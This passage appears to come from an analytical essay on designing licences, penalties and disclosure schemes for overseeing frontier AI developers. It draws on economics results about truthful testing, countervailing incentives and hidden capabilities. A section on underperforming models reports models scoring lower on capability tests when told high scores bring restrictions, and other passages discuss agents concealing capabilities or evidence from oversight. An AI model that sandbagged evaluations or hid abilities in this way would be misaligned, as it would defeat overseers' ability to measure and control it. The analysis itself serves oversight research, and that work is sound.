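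Singh and colleagues show that licences run into a problem when an overseer worries about several dangers at once, as overseers usually do. They prove that there is a menu that keeps out every non-compliant provider and attracts every compliant one if and only if the set of non-compliant services is closed and convex. *Closed* means that the set includes its own boundary, so a service exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. *Convex* means that any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant.

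Suppose a rule bans any service whose average score is 50 or more in biology or 50 or more in cyberattack. Model A scores 80 in biology and 10 in cyberattack, and model B scores 10 and 80, so both break the rule. But if the provider sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined service averages 45 on both tests and complies. On a chart with one score on each axis, the banned area is L-shaped, and the straight line from A to B crosses the permitted corner.

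Licences don't work here, because the combined service's average payoff from a licence is halfway between A's and B's. If the combination earns more on average than the licence's entry fee, so does A or B. The overseer therefore has to either admit a service that breaks the rule or exclude one that complies.

To be safe, the overseer could also ban every mixture. But a provider can score 25 on both tests by mixing a model that scores 50 and 0 with one that scores 0 and 50, so this would ban every service whose two scores add up to 50 or more, including a single honest model that scores 30 and 30. Alternatively, the overseer could change the rule, for example by banning services whose scores add up to 80 or more. The banned set would then be convex, but the rule would allow a model that scores 75 in biology and 0 in cyber.

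For dangerous capabilities, the average is arguably the wrong thing to regulate, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the combined service several times and will soon reach model A. An overseer that can see the individual models could test each one separately, but Singh and colleagues assume that the overseer can see only the service's output, like anyone who tests through an ordinary user account.

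They ran three experiments. In the first, a regulator banned three patterns of test results, and a provider mixed the three in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each banned pattern in turn gave the provider a profitable licence, while one that tested against all possible mixtures did not. The second used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The entry fee was 15 and the largest licence was 250. The licence for a model trained to rely less on the background reached the maximum as test results accumulated, while the licence for an ordinarily trained model never covered the fee. The third simulated a limit on unequal treatment of two groups. The licences kept out providers over the limit, but a provider close to it might stay out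 as well. These experiments check that the mathematics works on data, but no company with money at stake took part.

### Exaggerated claims and early stopping

Keeping bad applicants out is a different task from getting good ones to say how good they are. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that a natural licence does the first and fails at the second. Suppose an applicant reports the average benefit of its product before a trial, and the licence grows with how much better that report explains the data than zero benefit does. If the true average is μ, the report is *m* and the results are normally distributed with variance σ², the expected licence is *C* multiplied by

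exp(*m*μ / σ²).

This rises with *m* for every product that works at all. With μ = σ = 1, an honest applicant gets 2.7 times its cost on average, and one that claims a benefit of 3 gets 20 times its cost.

Noise creates a second problem because the licence depends on both the average and the variance. Statisticians call the variance a *nuisance parameter* here, since the overseer cares only about the average. If applicants may also report the variance, one with a worthless product can claim an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5 when the true variance is 1, and again expect a payoff of 2.7 times its cost.

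Ramdas constructs licences that avoid both problems. One scores the result with a bell-shaped curve centred on the reported average and compares this with the same curve centred on zero. The expected licence is highest when the report is true, whatever the variance, so an applicant that knows only its average can still report it honestly. Two independent observations are enough for non-negative results from any distribution with a finite average. Ramdas assumes a verifiable experiment and calls strategic manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle".

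Developers also tend to look at results as they come in. If the pass mark is fixed, a developer that can stop at any time can wait for a lucky streak. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contracts to this case. If the overseer pays only at the end, the contract deters bad applicants exactly when the licence divided by *C* is an *e-process*, a running score that remains an e-value no matter when the applicant stops. The graded licence above has this property, so even if the testers kept setting tasks and the developer could stop after any of them, a dangerous system would earn no more than 10 on average.

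Granting rewards before the test ends is harder, because the overseer can't take them back. Chugg and colleagues suggest granting them when the running score reaches set milestones. If the null hypothesis is true, the score has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. With *C* = 10, the overseer could grant 40 at the lower milestone and a further 600 at the higher one, because the expected total under the null hypothesis is then at most 40 / 10 + 600 / 100 = 10. An AI overseer could use such a schedule to widen a release in stages.

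*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) already applies this kind of contract to AI services, although it deals with hidden action, where a provider secretly sends requests to a cheaper model. Paying for each success doesn't prevent this if the customer leaves after the first one, because the provider then gets a single payment whichever model it uses. In benchmark data for two older Claude models, the better one succeeded 1.22 times as often but cost 3.4 times as much to run, so the provider would do better to use the worse one. Velasevic and colleagues show that the cheapest contract that works no matter when the customer leaves is again a multiple of a running likelihood ratio. They tested their contracts on data from deployed models, which brings their work closer to AI practice than most of this literature.

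### Which claims about AI are definite enough

Every contract in this section pays according to a result that both sides can look up, but many important statements about AI have no such result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra would rather outside investigators first produce and publish much more concrete evidence, and thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science.

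Developers' own frameworks can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% on whether it defines its risk thresholds in numbers. The framework named some public benchmarks and suggested that developers might adapt them.

Some claims are much better suited to a contract than others. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of claim, including those in the left-hand column below. The examples and verdicts are only illustrative.

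| Kind of claim | Example | Could a contract pay on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is below a threshold | Named testers will complete fewer than 10 of 100 set tasks in a month | Yes |
| The safeguards are adequate | Testers will find no way round them in 500 hours | Yes, for those testers and those hours |
| The evaluation was sufficient | No better test will reveal much more | Only if someone later runs a better test |
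| The remaining risk is acceptable | A catastrophe is very unlikely | Hardly, because the overseer would almost never see the outcome |

Even a claim of the first kind needs a baseline. A drug trial has one because some patients get a placebo. To set a false-pass rate for an AI test, the overseer has to know how a dangerous system would score, but the overseer may never have tested one. Models that developers have already rated as dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, could serve as a rough baseline, though the next dangerous model may have different strengths.

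Test scores raise another difficulty. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better. Lewis makes the same case against chess-style ratings, indices that combine many benchmarks, and METR's time horizons, which rate a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. If time horizons measured capability in units of constant size, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI.

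To decide whether a system is above or below a threshold, the overseer needs only a measure that ranks systems in roughly the right order. A sliding scale requires more. A scheme that charges a developer for each point of error in its forecast can still get an honest forecast of the score, but if the overseer sets safeguards in proportion to that score, it is assuming that ten more points mean the same increase in danger everywhere on the scale.

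A coarse menu may be the sensible choice anyway. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a principal that can enforce only what it can prove and bears a cost for each distinction it spells out in advance. Even when that cost is small, the best contract has a limited number of tiers, because eventually another tier costs more to define than it adds in incentives. This limit does not grow with the stakes, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still rely on phrases like "best efforts". By this reasoning, an AI overseer would do better to define two or three tiers that it can prove than to set a separate payoff for every benchmark score.

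## Capabilities can be hidden more easily than faked

The contracts modelled on drug trials assume that an applicant can't influence the result once a trial has started. AI developers can often influence test results, because they know their systems better than the testers do and may supply the testing tools. So an overseer needs to know which result a developer wants.

### Who wants to look capable

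A fast installer earns more by showing how fast they are, but a developer's audiences reward different things. Customers and investors pay for capability, while a government may respond to it with safeguards or a delay. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Developers that care about safety also have a reason to look strong. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can more easily pull its rivals towards safer practices when it is in the lead.

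Suppose that in the two-track example the developer's declaration is public, and customers take "above the threshold" as a sign of quality. If declaring "above" brings in an extra 20 in sales, hiding a dangerous system saves only 10, and the lowest workable penalty falls from 50 to 17. If it brings in 30, the lost sales cancel out the savings from hiding, and the overseer needs no penalty. If it brings in 40, even the developer of a safe system wants to declare "above", and the overseer has to guard against exaggerated claims of capability.

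The motives can cancel out only if both audiences see the same statement and care about the same ability. A developer that reports to officials in confidence can tell investors one thing and officials another. Customers also pay mostly for skills such as coding, while safeguards may depend on whether a system can help make a pathogen, an ability few customers want.

In economics, an agent has *countervailing incentives* if its type determines whether it would rather overstate or understate that type. The term comes from *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989), which studies a regulated company whose fixed cost is low when its cost per unit is high. A company that overstates one cost therefore has to understate the other.

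For example, suppose customers buy 20 − *p* units at a price of $*p*, and fixed cost is $10 lower for every extra $1 of unit cost. The regulator sets the price equal to the reported unit cost and reimburses the matching fixed cost.

- A company with a unit cost of $4 can report $5. It makes $1 on each of 15 units and loses $10 of reimbursement, so it gains $5 by overstating.
- A company with a unit cost of $14 can report $13. It loses $1 on each of 7 units and gets $10 more in reimbursement, so it gains $3 by understating.
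- A company with a unit cost of $10 loses by reporting anything else.

*Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) gives the general condition. A fully informed regulator would set terms for each type of company. Countervailing incentives arise exactly when some type in the middle of the range has terms that would leave a slightly different type just as well off as it is. Here that type is the company with a unit cost of $10. The regulator's best policy is then to give a band of companies around it the same contract. At a price of $10, a company with a unit cost of $9 makes $10 on its 10 units, but its fixed cost is $10 more than the regulator reimburses, so it earns no rent. The regulator saves money but can't tell the companies in the band apart.

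### Limits on measured capability

In late 2026, several proposals would have made a developer's permission to continue training depend on a measure of capability. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company to verify what it does. A second essay set out principles for a law. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, these include capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models unless safety and security improved to match.

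On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

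Such a limit would create countervailing incentives. A developer far from the limit gains by looking closer to it, because investors and customers like progress. One that has reached the limit gains by looking further away, since an honest figure would stop its next training run. (Investors do not always punish restraint. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news of its own voluntary limits, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.)

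A developer could make its model's loss look worse without making the model much less useful. Loss, like the logarithmic scoring rule, imposes an infinite penalty when a model gives zero probability to something that happens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer has obscured. They still think limiting pre-training perplexity would do more good than harm.

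Honestly reported figures can also mislead. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki but pointed out that the figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training when models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable.

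### What a test can prove

When a system breaks into a browser in front of the overseer's testers, they know it has that capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, since poor prompts, brief testing or trained refusals can also cause one, and some systems may underperform on their own initiative. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) base a theory of AI agents on the assumption that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". The same assumption roughly fits a developer that presents a system for testing.

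Suppose 20% of systems are dangerous, and the overseer uses the test from the two-track example, which flags 60% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. A flag raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 75%, while a clean result lowers it to about 10%. If the developer can reduce the detection rate for dangerous systems to 10%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 19%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. If nobody could fake a success, the test would never flag a safe system, and a flag would prove that a system is dangerous.

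In practice, developers can fake some successes. A model may have memorised the answers, or staff may secretly help it. The overseer can prevent most of this by running the model on new tasks itself, much as OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed flaws. The overseer has no equally good way to confirm that a model can't do a task, because someone may always find a better prompt.

### Silence and the worst case

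In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers would reveal the quality of their goods without any law requiring it. Suppose five developers sell systems with quality scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each can prove its score to customers. If they all stay silent, customers expect the average, 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 show their scores. Customers now expect 30 from a silent developer, so the one with 50 shows its score as well. That lowers the expectation to 20, so the developer with 30 does the same. Only the worst developer has no reason to show its score, so customers treat silence as proof of a score of 10. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

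The argument depends on several premises, and an overseer of frontier AI can't take any of them for granted.

**The evidence is verifiable.** A developer can prove to customers that its system is good at coding by letting them try it. An overseer worried about danger needs proof that a system can't do something. The developers of the safest systems would have to offer that proof first, but they can only show that their systems failed tests. This is weak evidence, so unravelling may never begin. Competition for customers can therefore reveal much more about what systems can do than about what they can't.

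**The argument assumes that showing the evidence does the developer no harm.** Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Cotra finds that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle practical problems. In the example, suppose that proving a score harms a developer as much as losing 15 points of reputation. The developer with a score of 30 would gain only 10 points by proving it, so it now stays silent, as does the developer with a score of 10. An overseer can reduce this harm by accepting evidence in confidence, but the developer can then make different statements to customers and officials.

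**Everyone knows that the evidence exists.** Ronald Dye objected in 1985 that a silent company may have nothing to show. Suppose each of the five developers has only a 50% chance of having evidence of its score. The developers with scores of 10 and 30 can then hide among those without evidence, and customers expect a score of 41 from a silent developer. If the chance is 90%, only the developer with 10 hides, and customers expect 24. Even a small chance that a developer has no evidence protects one with bad news. Cotra thinks much of the evidence about the risk of losing control of AI has yet to be produced, so a developer that pleads ignorance about it may well be telling the truth. For narrower questions, the overseer can require a specific test, so that a missing result looks suspicious.

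**The audience draws the right conclusion.** Customers have to notice what is missing and understand what they are shown. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that real sellers disclose selectively, bury bad news or make their products hard to compare. With food labels, for example, makers of healthier products tend to disclose voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy ones often do not.

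Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality. In each of ten rounds, participants faced tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and could either decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some of these systems were "lemons", economists' word for poor products that buyers can't tell from good ones. The researchers varied the share of lemons (low, medium or high) and how much participants could see of two quality scores, one for accuracy and one for the data behind the system.

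| What participants saw | Main result |
|---|---|
| Neither score | They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and learned little over the rounds |
| Accuracy only | They avoided more lemons and performed better, though the benefit shrank when lemons were common |
| Both scores (tested only with many lemons) | They avoided lemons but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time |

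Showing only accuracy was enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons. It helped people choose better systems when they used AI, but did not make them use AI more often. Participants who saw both scores still earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating to a good system.

The experiment supports requiring a few simple figures, at least for ordinary users. It does not test unravelling, because the researchers chose what to disclose and no seller could hide anything. Officials with technical staff would read a report differently from people judging hotel reviews.

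### Types that can imitate only some others

In an ordinary menu, any agent can choose any contract. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont asked in 1986 what changes if an agent's type limits what it can claim. In their model, type θ can send only the reports in some set *M*(θ). If developers can hide capabilities but not fake them, then

*M*(dangerous) = {dangerous, safe} and *M*(safe) = {safe}.

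The overseer no longer has to stop the developer of a safe system from claiming to have a dangerous one. In the version of the two-track example with a bonus, the overseer kept the bonus at or below 600 to prevent that claim, so the upper limit is no longer needed.

Hard evidence can also make a menu work when the single-crossing condition fails. In the early-release example, no fee could get only the developers of dangerous systems to wait, because early release was worth 20 to them and 10 to the others. If the overseer pays slightly more than 20 for waiting, both will wait. But if it pays only developers that demonstrate a dangerous capability, those developers wait, and the others release early because they can't claim the payment.

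The revelation principle needs an extra condition here. Green and Laffont showed that an overseer can still limit itself to schemes with truthful reports if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. Hiding capabilities meets this condition, since a system that can pass for a mediocre one can usually pass for a poor one. Bergemann and colleagues similarly derive a revelation principle from the assumption that AI agents can imitate only less capable ones. Exaggeration may not meet the condition. If every developer can inflate a score by up to 5 points undetected, a system that scores 50 can pass for one that scores 55, and a system that scores 55 can pass for one that scores 60, but the system that scores 50 can't pass for one that scores 60.

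### What the best scheme pays for disclosure

*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) works out how to reward an agent that can conceal options but can't invent them. The agent knows which technologies are feasible and shows the principal some or all of them. The principal can evaluate anything it sees and then decides what to do with it. A more capable agent has every technology a less capable one has, and some others.

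If the principal already knew the agent's capabilities, it could threaten the agent with the worst available treatment for hiding any of them, which Gan and Li call a "shoot-the-agent" mechanism. A principal that doesn't know them can't distinguish an agent that is hiding something from one with nothing more to show, so it must ensure that showing more never lowers the agent's payoff. The only other condition is that the agent receives a minimum payoff.

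Under an ordinary menu, the principal has to pay more than this. A fast installer who takes a contract meant for a slow one still works faster, and so earns more from it than the slow one would. But an agent that conceals its options gets what a less capable agent gets, so the principal only has to give it that much to make it honest. Gan and Li therefore say that the agent earns no information rent, although it may still do better than it would with a fully informed principal.

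As an example of their best scheme, suppose a government buys defensive work from developers whose systems have useful cyber skills, but restricts systems that also have dangerous ones.

| What the developer can demonstrate | Payoff if the overseer already knew | Payoff under a scheme that gets honest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing notable | 60 | 60 |
| Useful skills | 90 | 80 |
| Useful and dangerous skills | 70 | 80 |

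With the payoffs in the middle column, a developer with dangerous skills would show only the useful ones and collect 90. The overseer has to give the last two developers the same payoff, somewhere between 70 and 90, depending on how common each is and how much loss each adjustment causes. Gan and Li prove that the best scheme always gives agents what an informed principal would have given them over some ranges of capability, and a flat reward over the others. The reward is flat where an informed principal would have treated more capable agents worse, and keeping it flat requires the principal not to use everything it learns.

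The same logic applies to the two-track example when the overseer can't impose penalties. The overseer can treat both developers alike at 100 by paying the smallest workable bonus, or at 70 by requiring full safeguards for everyone. It can also treat them alike at a level in between by combining lighter safeguards with a smaller bonus.

In Gan and Li's model, a technology that the agent conceals goes unused, but a hacking ability that an AI developer conceals remains in the released system, where customers or thieves may find it. An AI overseer therefore has more reason than the model's principal to pay for disclosure. It also has reason to improve its own testing, since Gan and Li show that the principal does better when it has more options without the agent's help, though the agent may do worse.

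### Rewards and penalties

The two-track example has so far assumed that the test catches 60% of dangerous systems whatever the developer does. But a developer that would earn a bonus for a confirmed danger has a strong incentive to give the testers its best prompts and tools. If this help raises the detection rate to 95%, the smallest workable bonus falls from 50 to 30 / 0.95, or about 32.

A developer facing a penalty wants the test to find nothing. Suppose the developer can reduce the detection rate to 0.1 by withholding help or training the system to fail. The lowest workable penalty then rises from 50 to 300, three times what the release is worth. If the overseer leaves the penalty at 50, a developer that hides a dangerous system pays an average penalty of 5 and saves 30.

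| | Bonus for confirmed danger | Penalty for hidden danger |
|---|---|---|
| Result the developer wants | A flag | No flag |
| Detection rate after its efforts | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Smallest workable amount | 32 | 300 |
| Average cost if developers are honest | 30 to the overseer per dangerous system | 15 to the developer per safe system, from false alarms |

These detection rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far developers would raise or lower them. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and it favours rewards when the overseer depends on the developer's help. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that deterring AI agents that can erase evidence requires making violations less profitable, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or making concealment harder.

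Help from the developer gets the overseer a working demonstration of the danger, which is more useful than a disputed test result, although it does not lower the expected cost of the bonus. A smaller bonus is also harder to exploit. The developer of a safe system would have to buy safeguards for 30 before trying to collect a bonus of 32, so it would need to fool the test about 95% of the time to profit, compared with only 10% of the time for a bonus of 300.

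If the overseer sets the bonus too high, it will reward companies for building dangerous systems. For example, if it offers 50 because it expects a detection rate of 0.6, but developers raise the rate to 0.95, a dangerous system becomes worth 70 + 0.95 × 50 = 117.5, while a safe one is worth 100. The overseer should base the bonus on the highest detection rate that developers can achieve. It should also pay only after the developer has bought the safeguards, because otherwise companies could build dangerous systems just to collect the money.

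Even a well-set bonus removes the financial incentive to build a safer system. Adding a penalty restores some of it. Suppose the overseer tests every system and can impose a penalty of at most 100, the full value of the release. A developer that hides a dangerous system gets 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 90 on average. An honest one gets 70 plus 0.95 times the bonus, so a bonus of about 21 matches that. The dangerous system is now worth 90 to its developer, and a safe one is worth 95 after false alarms. Developers therefore have a reason to report dangerous systems and a small reason not to build them. The overseer pays an average of 20 per dangerous system instead of 30.

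## When developers do not know what their systems can do

The bonuses and penalties described so far are designed for a developer that knows whether its system is dangerous. Many developers will have only an opinion. A menu can get them to act honestly on that opinion, but the opinion may be wrong.

Suppose the penalty in the two-track example is 200, and a developer thinks there is a probability *q* that its system is above the threshold. The overseer's test flags 60% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, so a developer that declares "below" expects to pay

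200 × [0.6*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)] = 10 + 110*q*.

Safeguards cost 30, so the developer buys them only if it thinks its system has more than about an 18% chance of being dangerous. A developer that puts the chance at 5% declares "below" and expects to pay 15.5. If its system is in fact dangerous, the expected penalty is 120, and a dangerous system is on the market without safeguards even though the developer didn't lie.

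The overseer can lower the cutoff by raising the penalty. A penalty of 300, for example, puts the cutoff at about 9%. But to get a developer that puts the chance of danger at 2% to buy safeguards, the penalty would have to be above 490, which is close to the 600 at which even developers that know their systems are safe start buying them. The menu also treats a developer that bases its 2% estimate on months of testing the same as one that is guessing.

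### The elicitation gap

Developers learn what a system can do mainly by testing it, and a test shows only what the testers managed to get the system to do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what the system did in testing and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model is a claim about one test set-up unless it comes with an explanation of how the testers drew out the capability.

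Part of the gap between measured and actual capability comes from the testing budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with Irregular to test how models perform when given much longer to attempt cyber tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million would report 5% in good faith, without knowing about the higher rate.

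AISI found this only for cyber tasks, and it notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

Sometimes the available tests are too easy to show where a model's abilities end. METR calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model is expected to complete half the time. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and called this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. On May 8, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

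METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, so it needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the same difficulty with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks and received an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a contract had set a threshold of 30 hours, Anthropic could not have determined from METR's measurement whether Mythos Preview was above or below it.

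AISI has a similar problem. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models on its shorter cyber tasks, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

A model can also change after the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes two simulated attacks on computer networks. Mythos Preview completed the first, a 32-step attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed the second, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of that attack, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed the first attack in 6 of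 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. A developer that declared in April that Mythos Preview could not complete the second attack would have been honest but wrong about the later version. A contract should therefore name the version it covers and say when the developer has to make a new declaration.

Developers would find it hard to predict a new model's abilities from those of its predecessors because the trend keeps changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four broader measures, but several growth curves fitted the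 data about equally well.

### Models that underperform

Testing can also mislead a developer if a model underperforms. Bengio and colleagues report that, in some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. They also find that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. These experiments don't show how often models underperform in ordinary testing, but they mean that a developer may itself be the less informed party.

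Suppose a developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its system is dangerous, and believes its test catches 95% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. A clean result then lowers its estimate to just under 1%. But if dangerous systems underperform on the test so often that it catches only 40% of them, the actual chance of danger after a clean result is almost 10%.

The overseer's penalty gives the developer a reason to look for underperformance, but it can't make the developer report something it has failed to find. The overseer's later test may also miss underperformance. If the test catches only one dangerous system in ten, a penalty of 200 is too low to get an honest report even from a developer that knows its system is dangerous.

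### Does a menu make developers look?

A developer that does not know its type can often find out more, and the terms of the menu affect whether it does. Suppose again that the developer puts the chance of danger at 15%, but can run a test that shows for certain whether the system is dangerous. With a penalty of 200, a developer that doesn't test declares "below" and expects to pay 10 + 110 × 0.15 = 26.5. A developer that tests pays 30 for safeguards if it finds danger, and otherwise expects to pay 10 because of the risk of a false alarm, so its expected payment is 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 10 = 13. Testing therefore saves it 13.5 on average, before subtracting the price of the test.

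The saving depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | Choice without testing | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Below" | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 100 | "Below" | 13.25 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 200 | "Below" | 26.5 | 13 | 13.5 |
| 300 | "Above" | 30 | 17.25 | 12.75 |
| 600 | "Above" | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Knowing what its system can do saves the developer the most at a penalty of about 226, where it would otherwise be indifferent between the two declarations. Above that, the developer would buy safeguards without checking, which keeps the public safe, but the overseer learns little about the system. At 50 and 600, the limits of the range in which the menu separates the two types, this knowledge saves the developer nothing.

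Developers who are confident that their systems are safe have less reason to test them. With a penalty of 200, a developer that puts the probability of danger at 2% expects to save only 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 by testing. If that developer is overconfident, the overseer would want it to test more than any other, but the menu gives it very little reason to.

The analysis so far assumes that the penalty applies regardless of what the developer knew. Suppose instead that the overseer punishes only knowing misstatements, as a law with a good-faith exception might. A developer that hasn't tested its system can then declare "below" and pay no penalty, even if the overseer later finds the system dangerous. If it tests, there is a 15% chance that it finds a danger and has to spend 30 on safeguards. Testing therefore costs an expected 4.5 plus the price of the test and avoids no penalty, so the developer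 is better off not testing.

Cheaper tests would not change this, since the developer would avoid even a free evaluation because of what the results might show. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeated attempts.

### Punishing honest mistakes

A penalty that applies whether or not a developer knew what its system could do gives the developer a reason to test, but also punishes honest error. A developer might test as thoroughly as anyone could, miss an ability that emerges only with next year's tools, and pay as much as one that lied. Cautious developers might respond by buying safeguards they do not need or leaving the market. Some might also keep quiet about an ability they discover after release, if disclosing it would trigger the penalty.

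On the other hand, with a strict penalty, the overseer does not have to prove what the developer's staff believed. The penalty also makes the party best able to avoid a mistake responsible for it.

The overseer could compromise by excusing developers that ran a required set of tests and reported the results. Suppose those tests reveal the truth. A developer that runs them pays 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 on average, plus the price of the tests, because it no longer pays for false alarms. One that skips them still expects to pay 26.5. Before subtracting the price of the tests, the saving from testing rises from 13.5 to 22, so the excuse is fairer to careful developers and gives them a stronger reason to test.

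The compromise works only if the overseer can tell whether the developer tested properly. If developers could choose their own tests, they would have a reason to pick ones that find nothing, so that they could be excused and release without safeguards. The overseer would therefore have to specify the tasks, the tools and the budget. AISI wants evaluators to disclose limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model did badly because it is weak or because the test set limits that were too tight. An overseer would need the same details to decide whether to excuse a developer.

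### Paying developers to find out

The overseer could also pay for the information without watching how the developer gets it. Suppose it uses the quadratic scoring rule to reward a forecast of whether outside testers will get a system past the threshold. A developer that puts the chance at *p* and reports it honestly expects to earn *K*(1 − *p* + *p*²), where *K* is the rule's weight. If it first finds out for certain what the testers will achieve, it can expect to earn *K*. Finding out is therefore worth

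*K* − *K*(1 − *p* + *p*²) = *Kp*(1 − *p*).

If the research costs 5 and *p* is 15%, *K* must be at least 5 / 0.1275, or about 39. A developer that puts the chance at 2% needs a weight of about 255, so confident developers are again harder to persuade. The payment must also cover any safeguards that would follow from bad news. When *p* is 15%, these have an expected cost of 4.5, which raises the necessary weight to about 75.

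Scoring rules have this effect because the expected payment is a convex curve, so a forecaster expects to earn more by moving away from a middle estimate when better evidence justifies it. Menus work in a similar way, but an overseer can weaken the effect by adding a contract that suits unsure developers. For example, the new contract might require lighter safeguards, which cost 10, and carry a penalty of 70. A developer that knows its system is safe would still declare "below", and one that knows its system is dangerous would still declare "above". But a developer that puts the chance of danger at 15% would take the new contract, at an expected cost of 10 + 70 × 0.1325 = 19.3.

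That choice gives the overseer an honest "we don't know", but finding out now saves the developer only 6.3 instead of 13.5. A more detailed menu can therefore reveal more about what developers believe while giving them less reason to learn. (The overseer could instead pay outside evaluators to investigate, but they may have reasons of their own not to look hard.)

### Limited release and a second decision

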